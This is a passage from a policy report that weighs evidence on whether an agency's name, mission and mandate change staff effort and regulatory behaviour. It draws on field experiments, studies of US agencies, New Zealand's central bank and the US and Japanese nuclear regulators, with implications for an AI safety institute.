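An agency's mission can affect how hard its staff work as well as what they expect of each other. Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts more effort from people who share their employer's mission, but observing this in real jobs is difficult because people choose where to work. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided the problem by assigning people to a cause at random. (They published a later version in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2016.)

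Researchers recruited 207 students at an American college during the 2012 presidential election, some weeks after asking about their political views. Each student had 15 minutes to prepare campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Students who worked for the candidate of the party they favoured completed 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 completed by students who worked for the other candidate.

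Much of the gap came from students who refused to take part. About a third of those working for the other side completed no letters, compared with only one student whose views matched the campaign's. Among students who did some work, matching views raised output by 19%.

The 72% figure compares supporters with opponents, so it overstates what an organisation gains from staff who believe in its mission. Carpenter and Gong therefore looked separately at students who had declined to give either campaign any of a $100 prize and presumably cared less about the result. These students averaged 12.8 letters. Committed students averaged 15.8 when working for their own side and 7.3 when working for the other, so opposing the mission reduced output more than sharing it raised it. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the researchers could not randomly assign political commitment.

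Bonus pay made up for much of the mismatch between students and the side they worked for. Everyone received $20, and some students also earned a bonus of 50 cents or a dollar per letter. The bonus raised output by 86% among students working for the other side, from 6.3 letters to 11.8, but by only 13% among students working for their own.

A new agency name is usually a smaller change for staff than a transfer to the opposing party's campaign. Carpenter and Gong asked students to place themselves and both candidates on a seven-point political scale. Students one point away from their assigned candidate produced about as many letters as students who matched exactly, while students four points away produced almost seven fewer. If these results apply to agencies at all, a move from "safety" to "security" should barely affect an engineer who already tests AI models for help with cyberattacks.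 It could matter a good deal to a colleague who joined to study bias, especially once a minister has said that bias is outside the institute's scope.

Staff also seem to care what their superiors believe. In *What drives motivated agents*, a later experiment, people worked harder for a mission mostly when the person they worked for shared it, and the content of the mission mattered less. A minister could therefore discourage safety staff by appearing indifferent to safety, even if the staff's tasks stayed the same. Keeping "safety" in the agency's name would probably help little if staff already doubted the minister's interest.

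### Health workers in Pakistan

The students gave up fifteen minutes and had no career at stake. Muhammad Yasir Khan's field experiment, *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (2023), comes much closer to a government agency because it involved permanent public employees doing their normal jobs. Khan worked with the health department in Haripur, a district in northern Pakistan, and randomly assigned its 710 community health workers to several groups. The workers, all women, had spent 15 years in the job on average. They were supposed to visit every household in their area each month, but their managers didn't monitor these visits, and their pay didn't depend on making them.

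One group attended three monthly training sessions on the department's mission. They wrote down what they thought the mission was, then watched a video in which the district's chief health officer explained that no mother or child should go without basic health services. A facilitator asked whether they agreed and how the mission related to their work. The session ended with a refresher course in practical skills. Another group took only the refresher course, so Khan could separate the effect of the mission from the effect of meeting and training.

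A third group could earn a bonus of up to 2.9% of their salary for visiting more households than before. A fourth group received both the bonus and the mission sessions, and a fifth carried on as usual. To measure the results, Khan's team asked ten randomly chosen households in each worker's area whether she had visited in the previous month and what she had done.

| Group | Households visited in a month | Visits to pregnant women that included a check-up | Visits that included screening for tuberculosis |
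|---|---|---|---|
| No training or bonus | 35.3% | 35.9% | 36.0% |
| Mission sessions | +5.7 points | +6.0 points | +5.0 points |
| Bonus | +9.7 points | +0.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Mission sessions and bonus | +7.1 points | +5.6 points | +4.5 points |

The mission sessions raised the number of visits by about 16% and the bonus by 27%, while the refresher course alone had no significant effect. Workers who had attended the mission sessions also gave more check-ups and screened more people for tuberculosis, two tasks the bonus did not cover. Workers who had only the bonus did not significantly improve on either task. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory.

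Combining the mission sessions with the bonus led to fewer extra visits than the bonus alone. Khan attributes this to workers spending their extra time differently, for example on mothers and children and on households further from home. They gave up some bonus money to do so. A manager who counted only visits would have judged the mission sessions a poor addition to the bonus, although they improved the rest of the service.

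Khan also checked other explanations. Workers who discussed the mission alone with a facilitator improved as much as those who discussed it in a group, so peer pressure probably wasn't the reason. Workers who discussed the mission didn't feel more closely monitored than other workers, but they agreed more strongly that the department's mission matched their own thinking. A year later they were 10.5 points more willing than the control group to do a small extra job without pay, though the evidence for this lasting effect is weaker. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Khan (2025) again reports better performance across several tasks and better health among children in the communities served.

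Khan's experiment did far more to persuade staff than a government usually does when it renames an agency. The workers spent several hours on the sessions, including time discussing what the mission meant to them, and heard from the head of their own service. They also had more to learn about their mission than many officials would. *Mission creep and motivation among community health workers in Pakistan*, a blog post from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, describes how poor communication and a growing list of tasks had left workers unsure what their mission was. Staff at a new AI institute with a few dozen researchers probably already know what it is for.

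The sessions also reinforced a mission that the workers already broadly accepted, so the experiment can't show what happens when a government withdraws or replaces a mission. Carpenter and Gong's results suggest that such a change could reduce effort by more than reinforcement raises it, but only for staff who strongly object to the change.

### From individuals to agencies

If a name works mainly by changing what people expect of each other, it should matter most where they can't see what others are doing. An agency's staff soon learn which reports their director publishes and which inspections the director cancels. They are closer to the second player in the Stockholm experiment, who did not have to guess, so the agency's name should have little effect on what they expect. Outsiders have less information. An AI company may be willing to let a government institute test an unreleased model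 only if it expects its rivals to do the same, and the institute's name could affect that expectation. Job applicants also have to decide whether to join before they have seen how the agency behaves.

Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment by advertising the same job under two agency names and comparing who applied. Asking people what they thought of the names would be easier but less informative, because words can change opinions without changing conduct. In an earlier experiment in Mollerstrom's thesis, students cooperated less in groups that had used a quota to select some members than in groups that had selected everyone by performance. When Mollerstrom gave students in the quota groups a reason why the quota was fair, they rated the selection as fair as the other students did, but they still cooperated less.

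No participant in the four main experiments had to divide an agency's budget or face a minister, legislature or industry that wanted safety work to shrink. Even Khan's health workers, the closest to real regulators, did not have to choose between conflicting goals. Check-ups and vaccinations both served the department's mission, and nobody lost money when a worker did more of them. A drilling inspector who takes longer over a safety check may delay a company's production, and the company can complain to the inspector's superiors. Khan's results suggest that a clearly stated mission could make such an inspector more conscientious, but they provide no evidence on whether those superiors would allow the delay.

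## Statistical studies of agencies after signals and new mandates

Khan's health workers had superiors who wanted the work done, but safety regulators sometimes have superiors who don't. The best evidence of how regulators respond is the record of the inspections they made, the cases they brought and the licences they issued. Social scientists have searched such records, mostly American, for changes after a new agency head, a budget cut, a speech or a law. These events don't happen at random, so the reliability of each study depends on how well it rules out other causes.

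### New appointees and smaller budgets

For *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), the political scientists B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tracked the output of seven federal agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission. They made use of the change of president in 1981, when Ronald Reagan, who wanted less regulation, succeeded Jimmy Carter. They checked whether each agency's output shifted after a new head arrived, the budget changed, Congress passed a law or sent a signal, or the government reorganised the agency.

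All seven agencies responded to politicians. Appointments mattered most, and in five of the seven agencies output shifted immediately after a change of leadership. Budgets, legislation, congressional signals and reorganisations mattered less. Renaming an agency is more like a reorganisation or a signal than an appointment, so these results suggest that a new name alone is unlikely to change much.

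The effect of an appointment is hard to isolate, though, because a new agency head usually arrives with new orders from the president and sometimes a smaller budget. The ranking also comes from one short period, and laws might have ranked higher in years with more new statutes and fewer appointments.

Staff can also resist. In *Principals, bureaucrats, and responsiveness in Clean Air enforcements*, Wood (1988) counted how often the Environmental Protection Agency measured air pollution and acted against polluters each month from 1977 to 1985. Reagan's campaign against the agency temporarily reduced regulation, but Wood also found clear evidence that the agency pushed back. This is roughly what Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts.

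*Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2011) argues that presidents use appointments to reward supporters as well as to control agencies, and that filling an agency with political appointees can make it harder to direct. The 1981 data therefore show that agencies respond quickly when a president installs a head with a definite aim, but not that appointments in general give presidents control.

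### Presidential speeches about drugs

In *Policy Signals and Executive Governance*, Whitford and Yates (2003) tested whether presidents' speeches, which change no statute, affect what US attorneys do. US attorneys are the chief federal prosecutors in each part of the country, and they have wide discretion over which cases to bring. Whitford and Yates compared presidents' statements about the "war on drugs" with the prosecutors' work and found that prosecutors gave drug cases more attention when presidents talked about drugs more. Their later book, *Presidential Rhetoric and the Public Agenda*, extended the question to the Drug Enforcement Administration and to state and local police and courts.

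This is probably the best statistical evidence that official statements can shift an agency's priorities without a new mandate. It also fits the theory of career concerns, because a US attorney who hopes to become a judge or a senior official has good reason to notice what the president talks about, and the number of drug prosecutions is easy to report.

But presidents choose the US attorneys and can dismiss them, so the speeches came from a superior with a great deal of power over these prosecutors. Congress also passed major drug laws in 1986 and 1988, with long mandatory sentences and more money for enforcement. Prosecutors may have been responding to those laws, or to the same public alarm that prompted the speeches. *When the President Speaks…*, a later study of presidents and public opinion, points out that Whitford and Yates assume, without testing it, that presidents influence the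 public. If presidents do influence voters, some prosecutors may have been following local opinion rather than the president.

The speeches also asked prosecutors to do more of what they already did. The multitask theories suggest that a regulator would respond less strongly to a president who asked it to be more careful.

### Three coal mine laws

Congress passed three major coal mine safety laws, in 1941, 1952 and 1969, which differed considerably in strength. The 1941 act let federal inspectors enter mines and publish what they found, but gave them no power to fine an owner or close a mine. The 1952 act allowed them to order miners out when danger was imminent. But it exempted the smallest mines and targeted disasters that killed five or more people, which accounted for only a small share of deaths. The 1969 act covered every coal mine, required four inspections a year of underground mines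 and introduced fines.

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, used the death rate in coal mines to find out which of these laws worked. Their method was the interrupted time series, a set of repeated measurements that spans a reform. The analyst works out the trend before the reform, extends it past that date and checks whether the later measurements depart from it. A common form of the equation is

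death rate = a + b × (year) + c × (0 before the law, 1 after) + d × (years since the law) + error.

Here *b* is the old trend, *c* is the sudden change when the law takes effect and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. Suppose the death rate is 1.8 per million hours worked when a law passes, and has been falling by 0.02 a year. Five years later it is 1.5, a fall of 0.3. The old trend would have brought the rate down to 1.7 anyway, so only the remaining 0.2 needs another explanation. A simple before-and-after comparison would count the whole 0.3 as the law's effect.

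With several laws, the equation can have a separate *c* and *d* for each. The analyst then measures the 1969 act against the trend after the 1941 and 1952 acts. With three laws, the equation has eight unknowns, but one death rate a year gives only a few dozen measurements to estimate them from. Bad years can also cluster, which makes a result look more certain than it is unless the analyst corrects for it.

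Lewis-Beck and Alford found that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced the death rate, but found no significant reduction from the 1952 law. They linked success to five conditions: whether a law was the first of its kind, what it required, how strictly inspectors enforced it, whom it covered and what it aimed to prevent. They used these conditions to predict how well the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, then about ten years old, would do in other workplaces. They thought the first two conditions favoured it and the other three did not.

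The 1952 act shows how a safety mandate can fall short. It had "safety" in its title and gave inspectors more power than before, but most deaths fell outside its aim and coverage. More surprisingly, the 1941 act seems to have worked without any penalties, though it was more than a statement of purpose because it put inspectors underground for the first time.

*Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) also found that, under the 1969 act, the stronger inspectorate lowered rates of death and injury, while fines had a negligible effect. But the libertarian Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources* argues that there is no reliable evidence that the next major act, in 1977, made mines safer.

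Timing is the main difficulty with the coal study, because all three laws followed disasters. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968, the year before the strongest act. Some of the later fall in deaths may therefore be regression to the mean. Disasters also frighten mine owners and strengthen unions, which could reduce deaths even without a new law. In 1946, while the government was running the mines during a strike, it agreed on a federal safety code with the miners' union. An equation with a single break in 1941 cannot easily separate the effects of that code from those of the 1941 act.

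Death rates also measure results, so they are an indirect guide to an agency's priorities. But these are directly relevant to dual mandates, because the Bureau of Mines, which at first enforced all three laws, was also responsible for developing the country's mineral resources. It kept both jobs until 1973. If the estimates are right, two safety laws saved lives even though the agency that enforced them had a competing goal.

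### Hydropower licences after 1986

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses every American hydropower dam that the federal government doesn't own. For most of their history, FERC and its predecessor gave priority to power. In 1986 Congress passed the Electric Consumers Protection Act, which required the commission to give equal consideration to fish, wildlife, recreation and the environment. FERC kept its name and main job but gained a second goal that often conflicted with the first. Handler writes in *Savior, Villain, or Victim?* that the commission still has to weigh a project's environmental effects equally with its economic benefits.

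When a dam's licence expires, fish and wildlife agencies recommend conditions for the new one, such as leaving more water in the river. These conditions usually burden the dam's owner, so the commission has to choose between conflicting goals when it responds. Evidence of such choices is the hardest kind to get from most agencies. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) analysed 933 recommendations, about 13 for each of the 72 projects that the commission relicensed between 1980 and 1996. The 1986 act substantially changed the commission's decisions. The arrival of the Clinton administration, which was friendlier to environmental protection than its predecessors, had mixed effects.

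Kosnik reached a similar conclusion in *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process*, which examined nearly 500 licences issued between 1983 and 2005. Legislative and institutional constraints influenced the commission's decisions by far the most. Four presidents held office during those years, so the effect of the law doesn't seem to have depended on any one president.

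Some of this is due to the procedure the act set up, not just the phrase "equal consideration". The commission must accept the fish and wildlife agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with the law, and it must explain a refusal. In *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, J. R. DeShazo and Freeman (2005) centred their account of the commission on this pressure from other agencies. Like Biber, they thought Congress could protect a secondary goal by giving other agencies a reason and an opportunity to lobby for it.

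Courts added to the pressure on the commission. *The Decline of the Hydropower Czar and the Rise of Agency Pluralism* traces how judges interpreted water quality rules and older parts of the Federal Power Act that protect public land and provide for fish passages. An applicant, a state or an environmental group can challenge a licence in court, so the commission would have run a legal risk if it had ignored its new goal.

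The studies cannot easily separate the effects of the new wording from those of the new procedure, because Congress enacted both on the same day. Recommendations are also hard to compare over time, because the fish and wildlife agencies may have asked for more, or documented their requests better, once they knew that the commission had to answer them. The commission could then have accepted a larger or smaller share of the recommendations without changing its priorities.

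### Agencies that regulate and do something else

Those studies follow agencies through a change. Christopher Carrigan's dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), instead compares many agencies over the same few years to see whether regulators that also have other functions do worse. It became a book in 2017.

Carrigan used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which George W. Bush's budget office used to rate nearly all federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan matched the 1,062 programmes in the data to 144 agencies. Each agency received an average score from 0 to 100 for how well its programmes met their goals, with larger programmes counting for more.

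| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 |
| Runs no regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 |
| Runs both kinds | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies with both kinds of programme scored on average about 9 points lower than all other agencies, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for agencies' funding and political leanings, and also in a version that compared agencies within the same government department. That is about a fifth of the average mixed agency's score.

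The comparison with pure regulators is much less certain because there were only eleven. The raw difference is 15 points, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 14 points, based on a rough calculation from the published averages. The Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail*, a review of the book, says that mixed agencies scored 32% lower than other regulators. The averages imply that they scored 24% lower, and that the other regulators scored 32% higher than they did.

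In Carrigan's data, mixed agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest, a trivial difference. They seem to do both jobs less well, whereas critics of mixed regulators tend to assume that regulation suffers while the other function thrives. The share of an agency's budget that went to regulation also made no clear difference.

However, averages could hide what the multitask theories predict. If half of the mixed agencies neglected regulation and half neglected their other work, the two averages would still match. The scores also record whether a programme met its own stated goals, so a regulator that set an easy safety target and met it would score well even if it gave safety little priority.

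Carrigan also asked whether confusion about goals explained the gap. In federal staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29.1% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 31.9% at pure regulators and 32.3% at agencies that don't regulate. Agencies with clearer goals tended to score better, in line with Dewatripont and colleagues' theory of "fuzzy" missions. But a large gap remained after Carrigan controlled for the survey answers, so confusion was at most part of the reason.

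A follow-up study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes did worse. The likelier main reason was that they more often had to take conflicting stances towards the same people. An agency faces this conflict if it leases land to a company and also inspects that company, but not if it inspects companies and runs a museum.

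These data don't compare agencies before and after their functions changed, which limits the conclusions they can support. Congress may give several functions to agencies whose work is already difficult, and that difficulty could explain their lower scores. Carrigan replies that governments tend to break up the worst performers, which would make mixed agencies look better than they are, but this doesn't address how Congress assigned the functions originally. The raters also worked for a Republican president, and agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher. The expected score for an agency as conservative as the Department of the Interior was about 11 points higher than for one as liberal as the Department of Labor, a difference slightly larger than the penalty for mixing functions.

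Splitting an agency may not close the gap. Carrigan argues that some tasks need close coordination even when their goals conflict, and that separating them has drawbacks. He also doubts that a mixed mandate alone explains the failures of the US offshore drilling regulator.

### New Zealand's central bank gains and loses a goal

New Zealand added an employment goal to the mandate of its central bank, the Reserve Bank, and later removed it, which gives researchers a rare chance to look for an effect twice. Central banks raise interest rates to hold down inflation, but higher rates reduce employment in the short run, so an employment goal could in principle lead them to keep rates lower.

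The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's only goal was stable prices until 27 March 2018, when its agreement with the government began to also require it to support "maximum levels of sustainable employment" (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2018). Parliament then wrote the employment goal into law. The version in force from April 2019 kept the inflation target at 1 to 3% and listed employment beside it (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2019).

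Other things changed too. The agreement took effect on the day a new governor, Adrian Orr, started work. The bill that added the employment goal also set up a committee to make decisions that the governor had previously made alone (New Zealand Treasury, 2018). The pandemic arrived less than a year after the new law took effect.

Officials at the bank never thought the goal had made much difference. Within weeks of the 2018 agreement, its assistant governor, John McDermott, said in a speech that the goal would "reinforce the flexibility" the bank already had (Underhill, *McDermott says RBNZ limited in its ability to influence underlying employment trends*). The bank's 2022 review of its own record, *In retrospect*, concluded that its two goals had not conflicted. Employment was at or below its sustainable level when inflation was weak, and above that level when inflation was strong. In each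 situation, both goals required the same change in interest rates.

The New Zealand Treasury largely agreed. Its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) recorded the bank's view that the employment goal had made no material difference to its decisions, and the Treasury expected that removing the goal would rarely change them either. It advised ministers to rank price stability first in the bank's instructions and leave the law unchanged. However, it saw some value in amending the law as a signal, because expectations of inflation affect inflation itself.

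The new government had campaigned on changing the law, and that December Parliament passed the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023* under urgency. RNZ (2023) reported that the Green Party's finance spokesperson, Chlöe Swarbrick, called the bill "empty virtue signalling" and cited Orr's earlier evidence that the employment goal had made no discernible difference.

Some outside economists disagreed. Arthur Grimes, a former chair of the bank, had criticised the employment goal so publicly that officials left him off their first list of possible reviewers for fear of seeming biased, according to documents from the New Zealand Treasury (2026). The government instead chose Athanasios Orphanides, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Archer, a former assistant governor of the bank. They examined decisions from 2020 to 2022. Xinhua's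 *New Zealand review says COVID stimulus lasts too long* (2026) reported that they approved of the first response to the pandemic but found that the bank withdrew its support for the economy too slowly. They said it "took a full year" for policy to adjust, according to interest.co.nz's *The stimulus was too strong for too long* (2026).

Orphanides and Archer partly blamed the mandate. They found that it had added scope for discretion and guided the committee to focus less on price stability, according to Farrar's (2026) summary in *What the Reserve Bank got wrong and right with the Covid-19 response*. Inflation reached 7.3% and unemployment fell to 3.2%.

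Both accounts could be partly right. In hindsight, very low unemployment and high inflation were both reasons to raise interest rates. But in early 2021 nobody knew that unemployment would fall so far. A committee with an employment goal might have worried more about acting too early than too late, without ever feeling that its goals conflicted. The bank's own test for conflict between the goals would not have detected such an effect of the mandate.

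Central banks with quite different mandates made much the same mistake as New Zealand's, which makes a large effect less likely. The European Central Bank's mandate ranks price stability first, yet it began raising rates in July 2022, nine months after New Zealand, and euro area inflation peaked above 10%.

We can learn even less from the removal of the goal. The Reserve Bank had finished raising its main rate in May 2023, about seven months before the new law. Inflation returned to the target range by September 2024 mostly because of decisions the committee had made under the dual mandate. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Strong Progress Made On Post-COVID-19 Recommendations For Monetary Policy* adds that longer-term expectations of inflation had stayed near the middle of the range, so the employment goal had apparently not persuaded the public that the bank no longer cared about prices.

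Everyone in this dispute had some stake in it. The bank was judging its own record, and the finance minister who released the outside review belonged to a government that had campaigned against the employment goal.

### Which instruments changed behaviour

| What changed | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| New agency heads under Reagan | Output shifted at once in most of the agencies | The president's orders and budget cuts |
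| Presidential speeches about drugs | Prosecutors gave drug cases more attention | New drug laws, more money and public alarm |
| Coal mine laws of 1941 and 1969 | Fewer deaths | Disasters, unions and new methods of mining |
| Coal mine law of 1952 | No clear fall in deaths | Narrow aims and coverage may have limited it |
| Equal consideration for the environment in hydropower | Different licensing decisions | Pressure from other agencies and courts |
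| New Zealand's employment goal | The bank saw no difference, while outside reviewers saw less focus on inflation | A new governor, a new committee and the pandemic |

Wood and Waterman found that appointments mattered more than laws, while hydropower licensing changed more after a new law than after a new administration. The type of decision probably explains much of the difference, as the legal theory of mandates predicts. A hydropower licence is a formal decision that the losing side can challenge in court. Much of the output Wood and Waterman counted was enforcement, which judges rarely review and an agency's head can speed up or slow down.

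A new head can change an agency within months, but the next one can reverse the change just as quickly. Laws tend to take longer. The 1986 act, for example, could affect each hydropower dam only when its old licence expired and came up for renewal, but its effect then outlasted several administrations.

None of these studies found a clear case of words alone having an effect. Presidential speeches came closest, but the president could dismiss the officials who heard them. The coal law of 1941 had no penalties, but it gave inspectors access to the mines. The hydropower law relied on other agencies to insist on the new goal. New Zealand's employment goal had neither new money nor an outside body with power to enforce it, and it had the least visible effect.

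The multitask theories imply that removing a goal should change an agency's behavior more than adding one, but these cases don't support that. Hydropower licensing changed after Congress added a goal, and nobody has yet shown that New Zealand's central bank behaved differently after one was removed. Central banking is a weak test, though, because the employment and inflation goals usually favor the same decision, whereas promotion and safety may conflict every time a regulator inspects a plant.

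## Nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan

Legislators have tried to settle the conflict between promotion and safety by rewriting nuclear regulators' mandates. The US Congress took the job of promoting nuclear power away from its regulator in 1974, and Japan's parliament did the same in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. In 2024 Congress moved partly back toward promotion by ordering the US regulator to include efficiency and the benefits of nuclear power in its mission statement.

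### The 1974 split and Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) encouraged American companies to build nuclear power plants and also licensed them. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC, moving licensing and regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a forerunner of the Department of Energy. Congress wanted to "prevent safety from being compromised by promotional concerns", a Supreme Court phrase quoted by the NRC's lawyers in *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act* (Ezell, Gamin and colleagues, 2024).

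When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as regulator in January 1975, the name was new and the mandate was narrower, but most of the people were the same. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, who had worked under their own director since 1961, and its first chairman had been an AEC commissioner.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A stuck valve had let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. President Carter asked a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) severely criticized the NRC. The commission saw evidence of the AEC's promotional philosophy in key NRC officials below the top level, and thought the agency had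 sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. One serving NRC commissioner described the agency as still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, recommended studying possible accidents further before the Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classed the problem as "generic", meaning that it affected many plants, which allowed them to license the reactor two years later without resolving the problem. The NRC had also considered, as early as 1975, requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents, but industry opposition delayed them. Without a full display of core temperatures, the operators had more trouble working out what was happening during the 1979 accident.

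Inspections were no better. The Kemeny Commission found that the main inspector for the Three Mile Island reactor had finished an inspection shortly before the accident by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. Another inspector was worried because operators at a different plant had shut off emergency cooling during an incident in 1977. After raising the concern inside the inspection office for five months without result, the inspector took it to two of the regulator's commissioners, one week before the operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake.

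Some of these failures had little to do with promotion. The inquiry also blamed poor communication between offices and confusion about the commissioners' role. After years without visible harm to the public, officials had become convinced that plants were safe enough, which they could believe without wanting to help the industry. Kemeny's team also worked backwards from an accident and didn't systematically compare the NRC with the AEC. Removing promotion from the mandate was not enough to prevent these failures, but it may still have made the NRC stricter than the AEC.

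According to multitask theories, removing a goal from an agency's mandate helps only if the agency's superiors also stop rewarding that goal. The NRC's record fits this view. Licences remained its most visible product, and the inquiry found the agency so preoccupied with them that it neglected broader safety issues.

Kemeny proposed a total restructuring of the NRC under a single administrator from outside the agency, who could bring in "new blood". Carter kept the five commissioners but replaced their chairman and gave the new one more power. The NRC stepped up enforcement (Michigan Public, 2025) and created a separate enforcement office. It stationed inspectors at every plant, and in 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

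The NRC's name and basic mandate stayed the same throughout. The accident and the new powers, people and money that followed it probably did more for safety in practice than the 1974 law had. But the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, claimed in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that the NRC had continued to let serious problems fester for nearly twenty years.

### "Safety" inside Japan's industry ministry

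Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) began work in 2001. It had "safety" in its name but belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check NISA's work.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, NAIIC, whose ten members held 900 hours of hearings, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. It published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in 2012. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the commission, later wrote in an article with Ninomiya that it had found the disaster to be man-made and a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

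NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known that a tsunami could flood the backup power supply, yet neither acted. WSWS (2012), a socialist news site, quoted the inquiry's description of a relationship in which oversight "effectively ceases". Oversight weakened gradually. NISA lacked expertise, depended on the companies for information and often let them adopt safety measures voluntarily. In 2006 it asked them to check old plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO privately put off finishing its checks until 2016, and NISA didn't insist that it finish sooner.

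The electricity companies' federation also lobbied NISA over whether to adopt international recommendations on radiation, according to GEPR (2012), an energy policy site. GEPR objected to blaming Japanese culture, as Kurokawa partly had, because doing so implied that plants in other countries were safe. The Kemeny findings support this objection, since American regulators had also relied on companies' records and postponed awkward questions, even though they no longer shared an agency with the promoters.

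In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both of Japan's safety bodies. The government's Advisory Committee for Prevention of Nuclear Accident had made the regulator's independence a central recommendation. Five commissioners lead the NRA, which is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. Its staff generally may not return to ministries that promote nuclear power. Parliament also let the NRA apply new standards to old plants, and limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years.

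The advisers had discussed a body called the Nuclear Safety and Security Agency. Parliament instead created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose name mentions neither safety nor security, and it has been much stricter than NISA. Most reactors stayed shut for years while their owners tried to meet the standards it issued in 2013. From 2021 until the end of 2023, it barred TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In November 2024, it refused a restart for the first time under the new standards, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath a reactor at Tsuruga.

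So Japan's nuclear regulator became stricter even though its new name dropped the word "safety". The effect of the new law is harder to judge, because any Japanese regulator would probably have become more cautious after Fukushima, and courts and local governments also kept reactors closed. Political pressure has since returned. In February 2023, after the government had decided to rely more on nuclear power, the NRA's commissioners voted four to one for new rules that would accommodate reactors running for more than 60 years. Parliament then transferred the decision on how long reactors may operate from the NRA to the industry minister, though the NRA kept its name and independence.

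### A mission statement by order of Congress

President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024. It gave the NRC a year to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and "not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Congress had never before told the NRC what to put in its mission statement.

The old mission statement of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave the purpose of licensing and regulation as "to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". It also mentioned security and the environment. The new statement, which the NRC announced on 24 January 2025, still puts public health and safety first, but the NRC is now to protect them by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment of civilian nuclear energy technologies". It also includes "efficient and reliable" regulation "for the benefit of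 society and the environment".

The NRC's lawyers thought its legal mandate had not changed. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that Congress had told the NRC to remain consistent with the 1974 law. An early draft in the House of Representatives would have amended that law to add "improve the general welfare" to the NRC's mission. Lawmakers dropped the phrase, which might have let the agency weigh a reactor's economic benefits against its risks. The lawyers knew of no other country's nuclear regulator with efficiency in its mission statement.

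The commissioners disagreed about how far the text should go. Hanson (2025), in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, argued that "not unnecessarily limit" described what the agency should avoid and did not direct it to promote anything. Hanson also thought the phrase about benefiting society was redundant, since the law lets the NRC consider only health and safety in deciding whether protection is adequate. Wright, in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-24-0083*, read the Act as "a clear message" to modernise. The commission adopted the text Wright had written with Bradley Crowell, a Democratic colleague. Days earlier, the incoming President Trump had made Wright chairman.

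According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026), the NRC initially argued that "efficiency" in the Act meant what it had meant in the agency's principles since 1991. Under that reading, staff could meet the new requirement by carrying on as before, which would have been a mild form of decoupling.

The guidance that followed was more demanding. The NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), a report to Congress, describes safety and security as the agency's "North Star" but also asks staff to consider what can go right, to be bold and to accept mistakes as part of learning. Managers were to introduce measures of timeliness and efficiency during the 2026 fiscal year and revise employees' performance plans. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, these measures could change behaviour far more than the statement. By the time of *Mission Alignment*, however, the NRC had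 also incorporated a presidential order into the guidance.

### The 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, four months after the NRC adopted its mission statement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), quotes the ADVANCE Act and, citing Congress's instructions, makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, alongside keeping reactors safe. Congress had given a weaker instruction, which was not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. A duty to facilitate nuclear power comes close to the dual mandate that Congress ended in 1974, although an order cannot amend a statute and this one requires the NRC to stay within the law.

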